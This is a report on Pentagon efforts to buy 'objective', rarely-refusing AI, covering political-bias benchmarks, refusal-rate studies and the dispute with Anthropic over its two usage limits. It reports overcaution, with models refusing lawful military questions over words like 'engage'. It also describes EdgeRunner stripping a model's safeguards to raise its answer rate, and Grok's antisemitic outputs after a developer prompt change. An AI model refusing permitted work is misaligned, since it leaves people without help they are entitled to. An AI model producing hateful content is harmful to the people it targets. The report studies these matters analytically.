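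They also built a harder test, in which a model has to praise and attack each subject in 50 pairs. Each pair has one subject from the left and one from the right of American politics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. GPT-5.5 graded the answers for similarity of tone, using a list of 38 rhetorical tricks, and separately for helpfulness. In one example, GPT-5.5 itself wrote a long catalog of Christianity's harms but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam. Every commercial model scored below 50% for tone.

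Measuring both tone and helpfulness reveals when a model treats the two sides alike by hedging everything, which helps neither. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, the model's tone score rose from 39% to 51%, while its helpfulness score fell from 64% to 52%.

Some of their pairs are poorly matched. One sets "Systemic Racism" against "Rugged Individualism", and the templates call for a paragraph on how good each is. A model that declines to praise racism loses points for a distinction that most conservatives would also draw. Any paired test depends on someone first deciding which subjects deserve equal treatment, and that decision is partly political.

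In a study by another group at Berkeley, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans stated their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, then rated answers without knowing which model had written them. The researchers called an answer neutral if it won the highest approval that both sides could give it equally. The liberal side rated GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama higher than the conservative side did. Grok's average approval was nearly equal, at 0.60 from conservatives and 0.61 from liberals on a scale from 0 to 1, but its liberal rating was the lowest of the five models. Its balance also came partly from averaging opposite slants, since liberals liked its answers more on abortion and conservatives liked them more on deportation.

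When the researchers told GPT to write a short paragraph for each side, it did better than any of the default answers, with approval of 0.68 and 0.69. An earlier Stanford study reached a compatible result. Harrison (2025) reported that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models, and that many users trusted a model more after the Stanford researchers prompted it to be neutral.

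Other tests measure a model's own apparent opinions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from -100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Claude, Gemini and GPT scored as moderately liberal. Grok was slightly conservative on average, but its scores varied so much that the lean was not statistically significant. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) noted that some earlier studies placed Grok in the left-leaning majority, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight.

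The table compares the four developers' models, though the versions differ between rows. Higher scores are better in the first four rows, and zero means balance in the last two.

| Measure and tester | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness (Anthropic, November 2025) | 94–95% | 97% | 89% | 96% |
| Even-handedness, newer models (Phan and colleagues, May 2026) | 90% | 91% | 90% | 53% |
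| Similar tone for both sides (Phan and colleagues) | 39.3% | 40.5% | 38.0% | 25.2% |
| Helpfulness to both sides (Phan and colleagues) | 64.3% | 72.8% | 76.3% | 71.5% |
| Conservative minus liberal approval (Stray and colleagues, May 2026) | -0.06 | -0.07 | -0.12 | -0.01 |
| Liberal (+) or conservative (-) lean (*PoliticsBench*, March 2026) | +25 | +28 | +29 | -8 |

If Hegseth's concern was political slant, these results give him little reason to single out Anthropic. GPT leaned further left than Claude in the last two rows. Claude ranked last of the four models in helpfulness on contested subjects.

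Having moderate opinions is also different from treating people evenly. Phan and colleagues asked models to choose between US policy proposals and placed the models on a scale where Joe Biden sits at -9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Grok 4.3 was closer to the middle (+3.0) than Claude Opus 4.7 (-5.0) or GPT-5.5 (-8.0), but it was by far the least even-handed of the three. The January memo does not indicate whether a benchmark should reward moderate opinions or even-handedness.

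### Tampering by the developer

All these scores describe a model on the day of the test, and its developer can change it soon afterward. In early July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and produced other antisemitic posts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, blamed a system prompt update that xAI had made to nudge Grok toward a particular view. Days before the posts, xAI had added an instruction that the model should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

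Khlaaf argued in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that developers, and even adversaries, can always push a model toward a chosen view, which gives them "far too much control over our military systems". Her point is hard to dispute for a model that a company updates remotely, though "always" may be too strong for a copy that the military has frozen and runs on its own computers.

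No standard score exists for resistance to this kind of tampering. One partial measure is how easily instructions change a model's answers. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) gave seven commercial models a political questionnaire under different framing instructions. It examined how far the answers shifted, whether they shifted equally in both directions, and when stronger instructions stopped making a difference. A model whose answers barely shift should be safer from a rogue system prompt, though a developer could still retrain it. It would also be less useful to an officer who wanted it to argue like a foreign leader.

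Buyers can also ask for disclosure, but early results are discouraging. According to Hickok, xAI acknowledged political bias in its first model card for Grok 4 but gave no meaningful detail on what it had done about it, and the later card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

Versions of one developer's model can differ more from each other than rival products do. On Anthropic's question set, Grok's score fell from 96% to 53% between November and May. Different settings and graders may explain part of the drop, but the other three developers' scores changed by at most six points. On the test of tone and helpfulness, Grok 4.1 Fast had the best combined score of any commercial model and Grok 4.3 had the worst. A certificate of objectivity for "Grok" would therefore mean little without a version number. To meet Hegseth's 30-day target, the department would have to repeat all the tests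 quickly for each new release.

### Does ideological tuning make a model less truthful?

Hegseth's ban on ideological tuning assumes that such tuning makes a model less accurate. The best-known evidence is the Gemini episode of February 2024, which Trump's order appears to describe. Gemini's image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, including German soldiers of the Second World War. Google suspended the feature for images of people and explained that it had tuned the software to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The episode fits Hegseth's description well, because tuning for a social aim produced false pictures of history.

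*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) describes a controlled experiment that further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of slanted but defensible answers. One set contained 50 pieces of workplace advice that attributed individual complaints to systems and structures, much as a DEI consultant might. The resulting model moved left on subjects unrelated to the workplace, about 90% as far as a model trained on 200 openly left-leaning economics answers. If a developer's tuning works the same way, a modest attempt to make a chatbot inclusive could also shift its answers on crime or the environment.

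The same experiment also weakens the claim because tuning toward the right had the same kind of effect. After training on free-market economics answers written in the usual chatbot tone, one version of the model produced the claim that genes explain 70% to 80% of the gap between black and white Americans' IQ scores. The original model had given a dismissive answer about the same research. Right-trained models also answered "starboard" rather than "port" more often when asked about physical directions. Grok's outburst in July 2025 is similar evidence, since the instruction behind it was aimed against political correctness. A ban on tuning that lowers truthfulness would have to cover both directions, but Hegseth's memo named only "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion and social ideology".

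Nearly all of this tuning left general ability intact. Scores on a set of school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original, except in a model trained on false claims about food safety, which lost 16 points. But mathematics is a poor proxy for knowledge of history or weapons, and Graham and colleagues did not report a test of ordinary factual recall. The political shift was much smaller on an outside survey-based measure than on their own. Mixing in an equal amount of neutral training data weakened the shift, especially for the right-leaning model. Commercial developers tune on far larger and more varied data, so the shift may be smaller in their products.

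Training a model to be truthful can shift its politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues at MIT trained reward models, which score another model's answers during its training, on popular collections of true and false statements. The reward models then tended to favor left-leaning views. The result does not show whether those collections contain a hidden slant or some true statements are more common on the left. In either case, a developer who followed the January memo's demand for truthful answers might produce a model that failed a test of political balance.

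Errors seem to be more common on political topics. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions about news articles and looked for statements that the articles did not support. These statements were concentrated in contentious topics, but whether the outlet was left-wing, centrist or right-wing made only a modest difference.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Hegseth's. Tuning a model to lean left or right can make it say false things about politically charged subjects, but there is little sign that it worsens the model's work on anything else. A left-leaning model is also not necessarily inaccurate. Claude models leaned left in both of the spring tests, and their successor ranks first for accuracy on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

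Tuning can also reduce slant. Phan and colleagues used roughly 1,000 training prompts to raise a small open model's score on Anthropic's even-handedness test from 82% to 98%, higher than any leading commercial model they tested.

To show that tuning had harmed a product, the Pentagon would need to compare the same model with and without the tuning, but suppliers normally sell only the finished version. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), told DefenseScoop that the government could do far more testing if companies handed over their weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. An Anthropic official told the same reporter that the company does not share them.

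### Enemy intentions and target lists

The discussion so far concerns questions that have a correct answer and disputes with two recognizable sides, but much military work involves neither. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute asked what objectivity means for judging an adversary's intentions or recommending targets, which raises two different difficulties.

An adversary's intentions are facts of a kind, but they are hidden and can change, and a leader may not have decided what to do. If a model estimates a 30% chance that a brigade near a border will attack, and the brigade goes home, that outcome doesn't show whether 30% was a good estimate.

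Target priorities are harder still to test, because even hindsight doesn't show which ranking was correct. Whether to strike a radar before a fuel depot depends on what the commander wants to achieve and how much risk to civilians he will accept. If a benchmark scored such rankings against an expert's list, "objective" would mean agreement with that expert. The political tests don't help either, because approval from both sides is a sensible measure for an answer about gun control but not for an assessment of an enemy's plans.

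The best reply is that testers can break these tasks into parts and measure each one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposed that the department run its own tests for particular missions. Its examples include whether a model correctly identifies objects in satellite images, whether it follows the rules of engagement for a given situation, how much its performance deteriorates under stress, and how easily an enemy can manipulate it. It also warned about overconfident outputs.

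Checking calibration solves much of the problem of testing forecasts about intentions. A single 30% forecast can't show whether a model is accurate, but about 30% of several hundred such forecasts should come true. For target rankings, a tester could check the underlying facts and whether the ranking follows the commander's stated priorities. The tester could also adapt Anthropic's paired prompts by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and checking whether the ranking changes.

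This reply is convincing for most questions a staff officer would ask. Its practical limits are that there are rarely hundreds of war forecasts to test, and that a clever enemy will try to behave unlike the test cases. The tests it recommends also have almost nothing to do with wokeness. Two models could pass them all and still rank the radar and the depot differently, because the commander's stated priorities didn't settle the order. The choice would then depend on the operation's purpose, which the commander has to decide.

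## Mission relevance, refusals and usage restrictions

An accurate model is of little use to an officer if it will not answer. Hegseth seems to have had this problem in mind when he complained about models that "won't allow you to fight wars". But a military request can fail at several points, and different organizations control those points.

### From the request to the answer

A staff officer might ask an LLM to summarize the options for striking an enemy air-defense site. Military planners routinely write such summaries, and in a war the request would normally be lawful. The application first adds its operator's system prompt. A separate filter program may then scan the text for signs of violence or weapons work. If the request passes, the model either writes the summary or declines, depending on its training. A second filter may check the answer before the officer sees it.

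The usage policy plays no part in this sequence, so an officer who broke it might well get an answer anyway.

| Layer | Who controls it | What changing it takes | What the officer sees if it blocks the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal learned in training | The developer | More training and testing, or a separate version of the model | A message declining the request, or a vague answer |
| Operator's instructions | Whoever runs the application, such as the department or a contractor | Editing a text | A message that the tool is for other work |
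| Filters | Whoever hosts the model, often the developer or a cloud company | Changing or removing a separate program | A blank or interrupted reply |
| Usage policy or contract | The developer and the buyer | Negotiation and a signed amendment | Nothing, unless someone enforces it |

Operators can prevent many refusals by editing the system prompt. A model told that its users are military planners may answer questions it would refuse from the public, but a developer can also train it to decline some requests whatever the operator writes. Filters are "much easier to change or remove" than a model's core behavior, according to FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*.

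An "any lawful use" clause changes only the last row of the table. The officer can ask for the strike summary without breaching the developer's terms, but a model trained to decline such requests will still decline. This happened with ChatGPT, at least at first. According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, OpenAI accepted the clause but offered the department the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with its standard guardrails. Google and xAI had already accepted the clause and, as a separate step, removed some restrictions from their models.

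Anthropic, by contrast, had trained Claude Gov to refuse less but kept its two exceptions in the contract. The strike summary presumably fell outside both exceptions, since a person would choose the target and nobody would be spying on Americans.

### A contract for fewer refusals

A buyer can use a contract to change a model's training, but only by specifying how the model must behave. The Pentagon tried this with OpenAI. Documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show that the department wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

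Whether OpenAI ever agreed is in dispute. According to *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), a summary of the Intercept's findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the phrase appears in an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract. A separate document shows both sides accepting that version on 6 February 2026. OpenAI called the text an early draft and said the department had removed the phrase at the company's request. But the Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft.

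A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version in force. Hours later, after the Intercept contacted OpenAI, the Pentagon's lawyers withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon spokesman then said the phrase was not in any current contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether it was in an earlier one. The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals and knew it had to ask for them separately.

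### How often commercial models refuse

The highest published refusal rates come from a March 2026 study by FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, which sells AI models to the military. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI, aiming for realistic, common ones that a model was likely to refuse. The company tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions.

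A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". A second model then classified each matching reply as a refusal, a deflection (a generic answer or a change of subject) or an admission that the model lacked the information. The researchers counted blank replies separately because they probably came from filters. The table gives percentages for some models from the Pentagon's four suppliers, with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 for comparison.

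| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
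| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused less often than any other public model except DeepSeek R1, while GPT-5.2 refused almost everything, so these figures do not support Hegseth's case if he was aiming at Anthropic. Settings also affected refusal rates. Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often when it reasoned step by step before answering.

The rates are a poor guide to how often models refuse on an ordinary working day, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. The company keeps those questions private, though US military members and civil servants can ask to audit them. It also has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models suit soldiers badly. However, its method may have missed some evasive replies, since a reply without any of the telltale phrases presumably counted as an answer.

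Two university studies found far fewer refusals. In *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a Virginia Tech team with some funding from the US Navy gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question was about what limits an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%. The team had checked the questions by hand to keep out violent content that might set off a refusal.

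*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from universities in Hong Kong and mainland China, tested whether nine models would recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios from wars since 1945. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 8.1%. Three small models that can run on a laptop refused 1.5% or less.

Claude refused less than GPT in both the EdgeRunner and the WARBENCH tests. In the Virginia Tech test it refused more, but the numbers were tiny. Claude 4.5 Haiku refused six of 519 questions, and GPT-4o refused almost none. None of the three teams tested Claude Gov or used a sample of real prompts from service members. The department could presumably draw such a sample from GenAI.mil.

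### Versions built for the military

Anthropic released Claude Gov in June 2025 for strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment. It gave the models the same safety testing as its other products. Besides refusing less with classified material, the models were supposed to be better at languages important to national security and at interpreting cybersecurity data. Anthropic gave no refusal rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was. The military reportedly used Claude in its January 2026 raid in Venezuela, which suggests that neither its training nor its contract kept it out of combat operations.

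Other companies have started from models that anyone can download and retrain. Scale AI built Defense Llama on one of Meta's Llama models, using military doctrine, international humanitarian law and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). EdgeRunner trained a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The company reported that the resulting model matched or beat GPT-5 on four sets of military questions, with exceptions at two settings (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, *EdgeRunner 20B*, 2025).

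EdgeRunner's model had learned a lot about the military, but it refused to answer the veterans' questions almost as often as the original OpenAI model did (96.7% versus 97.0%). A buyer who tested only the model's military knowledge would have missed these refusals.

The company then altered the finished model's safeguards. The model went from answering 3% of the veterans' questions to about 70%, and its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. Raising the answer rate to 93% lowered those scores by 14%. FitzGerald and colleagues concluded that such changes are a stopgap and that the military needs models built for it from the ground up. EdgeRunner stands to gain from that conclusion, but it was also reporting the failure of its own cheaper fix. The company would keep safeguards that do not interfere with a mission.

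Less is known about the versions of ChatGPT and Grok that joined GenAI.mil at the end of August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department described ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs" but also as "a familiar commercial experience". It was intended for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administrative documents, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work mentioned travel forms. Few of these tasks are likely to provoke a refusal.

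OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), published in February, had promised a "custom ChatGPT", while Semafor described the product as the ordinary ChatGPT. Both could be right if OpenAI customized the hosting and security but did not change the model. The companies' 2025 contracts allowed for deeper changes, since they provided for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses that included intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, according to The Intercept (2026).

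### What "mission relevant" could mean

Hegseth never defined "mission relevant", but two measures that he ordered in the January memo, usage and mission impact, could give it some content.

GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, more than half of the people who could use it (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). But high usage may reflect orders from above. One official said that his staff could not bring him a product unless they had run it through AI at least once (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Refusals can also increase recorded activity, since an officer who rephrases a question five times generates more of it than one who gets an answer immediately.

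Mission impact is closer to what a commander would want to know. Measuring it means comparing the same work with and without the model, or with two different models, and recording the time, the errors and whether the plan improved. Another official gave Vincent a rough comparison, saying that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed the lack of AI agents and of connections to other software, such as email, rather than refusals or ignorance. If that is typical, a model's relevance depends heavily on software that its developer may not control.

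A buyer could use a test of military knowledge to assess a model that the military has not yet used. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), published in September, presents such a test, with 2,638 open questions and 973 multiple-choice questions on matters such as what a unit is for, when a procedure applies and what an exercise implies. The team, from two South Korean universities and the defense company Hanwha Systems, based the questions on public US military doctrine and ten years of defense news. The test could show whether a model understands an officer's vocabulary, but not whether it would write a good strike summary.

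A model's relevance also depends on the mission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that users of Maven, a military data platform run by Palantir, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending the decision to replace Claude, so his ranking deserves some suspicion. But his remark that the models have "different attributes depending on the mission" is sensible, and it makes "mission relevant" a poor basis for permanently approving or rejecting a model.

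### The case against civilian guardrails

Developers train commercial models to refuse some requests, partly to stop the public from using the models to hurt people. An officer planning a strike also intends to hurt people, but has legal authority to do so. Mieke Eoyang, the former Pentagon official, was right that safeguards against violence are poorly suited to this user. The problem affects defensive work too. As FitzGerald and colleagues point out, soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them.

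Johns and colleagues found few refusals, but these tended to concern serious decisions, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. A refusal at such a time leaves the operator to proceed without help. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B declined some questions about weapons control status, the orders that govern when a unit may shoot. Words like "engage" and "hostile intent" seem to have triggered these refusals, even though the questions were about following the rules.

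Refusals also don't consistently reflect how dangerous a scenario is. In the study by Li and colleagues, all three American commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence was just as bad.

The three small models refused least and had the worst legal record, recommending a lawful action in only 31% to 39% of the cases that tested obedience to the laws of war. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that refusals are "completely decoupled" from such obedience. Their conclusion fits the large commercial models better. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but had a slightly worse legal record, at 88.5% against 92%.

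### The case for limits on unreliable models

Albergotti reported that Anthropic said it was worried the military would push its models beyond their abilities. The same studies give this worry some support. Li and colleagues scored the quality of each recommendation from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 when the two sides were about equally strong but 0.76 when one was more than three times as strong as the other, and every other model also did worse in lopsided fights. Disproportionate force was the most common legal violation, followed by attacks on protected sites. Three of the nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, graded all the answers using checklists written by experts in military law, so small differences between the scores mean little.

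In tests at Virginia Tech, the best models chose the right rule about 95% of the time. They were better at spotting facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing military advantage against harm to civilians. Johns and colleagues judged it "premature" to use general-purpose models for military decision support without additional controls, even though they counted every refusal of a lawful question as a failure.

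For the officer with the air-defense site, a fluent summary that overlooks a hospital beside the radar would be worse than a refusal. EdgeRunner also tested models on 1,047 AI-written questions, many of which had no answer because the AI had invented terms or left out essential details. One asked about weaknesses in "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without saying which carrier. DeepSeek R1 answered 67% of the questions and said it lacked the information for fewer than 2%. A buyer who judged models only by how rarely they refuse would favor a model like R1.

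Some refusals are desirable. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test in which eight models received 322 requests for help with violations of the laws of war, such as targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests. Hegseth's standard allows these refusals, since he objected only to limits on lawful use. But the requests were blatantly illegal, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cautions that a model that refuses openly illegal orders may still handle unclear cases badly.

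None of this proves that the supplier should set the limits. The military would reply that it tests its own weapons and decides how to use them, and that a developer in San Francisco knows little about air defenses. This argument is strong in principle, but it depends on the Pentagon being able to do the testing, and Kane and Chaudhry found that it lacked the capacity. Until that changes, a developer's warning may be the best information a commander has.

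### Telling ideology from caution

A safety limit and an ideological one can have the same wording. For example, a ban on use in autonomous weapons may reflect the model's error rate or a belief that machines should never decide to kill.

One way to tell a reliability limit from a moral one is to ask what would persuade the developer to lift it. If better test results would be enough, the limit is about reliability. A buyer could ask the developer what error rate it would accept and under what conditions. A developer that can't answer probably has another objection. The method is imperfect, because a company can present a moral objection as an engineering one by setting a target no model could reach, and many people hold both objections at once.

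Anthropic's two exceptions give different results under this test. Its fear of pushing models beyond their abilities is a reason to keep them out of fully autonomous weapons for now, but that reason would weaken as the models improved. Better models wouldn't weaken the objection to mass surveillance of Americans, because greater accuracy would only make the surveillance more effective. That objection rests on a political value about what a government may do to its citizens. Hegseth could plausibly call it ideological, but it has nothing to do with DEI, and Americans of both parties hold it. His own view that the law should be the only limit on military use is also a political value.

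Testers can check the cause of a trained refusal without relying on the developer's explanation, by changing one detail of the request and seeing whether the model still declines. Politics is a likely cause if the answer depends on which country is fighting, whereas a safeguard that reacts to the word "engage" is merely crude. The Chinese model Qwen 3 Next declined questions about the law of neutrality, perhaps because they touched on sovereignty and borders. The American models' refusals over the Arab-Israeli conflict look political too, but Li and colleagues had removed the names of countries from their scenarios, so it is hard to be sure what the models were reacting to.

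Such cases are a small part of the evidence. FitzGerald and colleagues set out to measure refusals that mostly concern violence, terrorism and military technology. A developer of any political persuasion would have reason to block those subjects for anonymous members of the public.

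## The break with Anthropic, December 2025 to March 2026

In the winter of 2025–26, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to stop a missile attack on the United States. Officials later cited the answer they attributed to Amodei as a reason to distrust the company, but Anthropic denies that he gave it.

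### The missile question

The two sides were already negotiating Claude's place on GenAI.mil. In the fall the department had told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Michael's question tested the first ban, because a missile defense system may have to choose a target and fire before a person could decide.

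*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gave the first account of the exchange on 24 February. A Washington Post report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, gave a different date and a different weapon. Michael told the story himself twice in early March, to Pirate Wires (2026) and on the All-In podcast. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* summarized the podcast account.

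| Account | Date of the exchange | Threat | Anthropic's reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, from people familiar with the administration | Early December | Hypersonic missiles | Check with Anthropic during the attack |
| Albergotti, from people familiar with Anthropic's view | Early December | Hypersonic missiles | An exception for missile defense |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, from a defense official | January | A nuclear intercontinental missile | "You could call us and we'd work it out" |
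| Pirate Wires, from Michael | Not given | A hypersonic barrage, with 90 seconds to act | Maybe an exception, but "just call me every time something happens" |
| SecurityWeek, from Michael's podcast interview | Not given | A Chinese hypersonic missile, with 90 seconds to act | "OK, we'll give you an exception for that" |

In a court declaration on 24 March, Michael said the conversation took place at a contract meeting on 4 December. He said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits.

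Anthropic's spokesman called the phone-call story "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed missile defense. Those drafts would be better evidence than anyone's memory of a meeting, although Michael said that 20 people in the room could back him up. Michael also said on the podcast that Anthropic had offered an exception for the missile case, so the disagreement is about whether it would have applied automatically or only after a call, which would be useless with 90 seconds to act. Amodei may have improvised a poor answer that his company then corrected in writing, in which case both accounts are partly right.

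Even by Michael's account, Anthropic could not have stopped the launch. Its policy was only a contractual limit, so an officer could still have fired and hit the missile without calling Anthropic, though doing so would have breached the contract.

Michael's broader complaint is harder to answer. He told Pirate Wires that after taking over the department's AI work in August 2025, he found "25 pages of terms and conditions" in the existing agreements, including a ban on using Claude to plan kinetic strikes (attacks with physical force, such as missiles or bombs). He began testing the terms one scenario at a time. When he described a laser that automatically shoots down a drone swarm over a base full of sleeping soldiers, Anthropic granted an exception for that too. But he could not predict every exception that a department of three million people would need over the next 20 years. Any list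 of forbidden uses has this problem, but it is much smaller with two prohibitions than with 25 pages of them.

### The raid that captured Maduro

US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in early January 2026. They used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. Afterward, someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's role. A senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and alerted the Pentagon, Albergotti reported.

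Michael was alarmed. He recalled wondering what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such operation and left people at risk (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). He went to Hegseth, and the department's leaders realized how much they depended on a single supplier. He told Pirate Wires that this was the "trigger point" in the negotiations. By his account, Anthropic had been fishing for classified information and had implied that it might withdraw Claude if it disliked how the military used the model.

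Anthropic disputed this, saying it had raised no concerns with its partners outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The district court later examined what appears to be the same inquiry and found nothing in the government's record to show whether the Anthropic executive was worried about Claude's competence, the operation's legality or something else. Michael identified no step the company had taken to stop the use, and before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that he had no objection.

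Michael's statements are also hard to reconcile. He complained that Anthropic's terms forbade planning kinetic strikes, and the raid involved kinetic strikes. Yet in a memo on 2 March he wrote that the existing contract "clearly permitted" the use that Anthropic had questioned. He may have been referring to different agreements, since some dated from the Biden administration. If the memo is right, Anthropic's terms did not prevent a major combat operation.

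His worry about dependence was reasonable, since any LLM, not just Anthropic's, might refuse a request at a bad moment. In the published tests of military questions, GPT models generally refused more often than Claude did. The obvious remedy was to have more suppliers, and Michael approached OpenAI and began bringing in xAI and Google. He said he wanted all of them on the same terms because "I need redundancy".

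### Anthropic's two exceptions

Hegseth's January memo made the demand on Anthropic a rule for every AI contract. On 15 January, three days after the speech at Starbase, Amodei sent Michael a detailed defense of narrower limits. He wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. The two men kept trading drafts until early March.

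Amodei gave his fullest public explanation in a statement on 26 February. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but wrote that using it for mass domestic surveillance "is incompatible with democratic values". The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but AI could automatically combine them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", and do so for everyone.

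His objection to fully autonomous weapons was less absolute. He considered partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to defending democracies. He thought that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to run them. He said that Anthropic had offered to help the department improve the systems' reliability and that the department had not accepted.

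Amodei defined the weapons in question as those that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Read literally, this definition would cover an automatic missile interceptor, which Anthropic says it was willing to allow. The older contract wording, "lethal autonomous warfare", has less of this problem because destroying an incoming missile need not kill anyone. The loose wording of the first exception helps explain why Michael kept raising scenarios.

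Anthropic gave technical reasons for keeping the limits, but it also said in a court filing that removing them would "contradict our deeply held values". Amodei said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, neither exception had delayed the military's use of Claude.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said on the same day that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and wanted only to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". On the face of it, neither side expected the military to do what Anthropic's terms forbade, and the dispute was over who had the authority to forbid it.

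### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. He brought his deputy and general counsel, along with Michael, Parnell and Michael Duffey, whom the January memo had made responsible for the contract clause. One senior defense official told Axios that the meeting was "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source called it cordial.

The government has not disputed the account of the meeting by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to the district court's summary of her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the department had other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over it. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure. When Hegseth brought up the inquiry to Palantir, Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised any concerns about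 the raid.

Hegseth then gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. A defense official had told Axios before the meeting that "the only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them".

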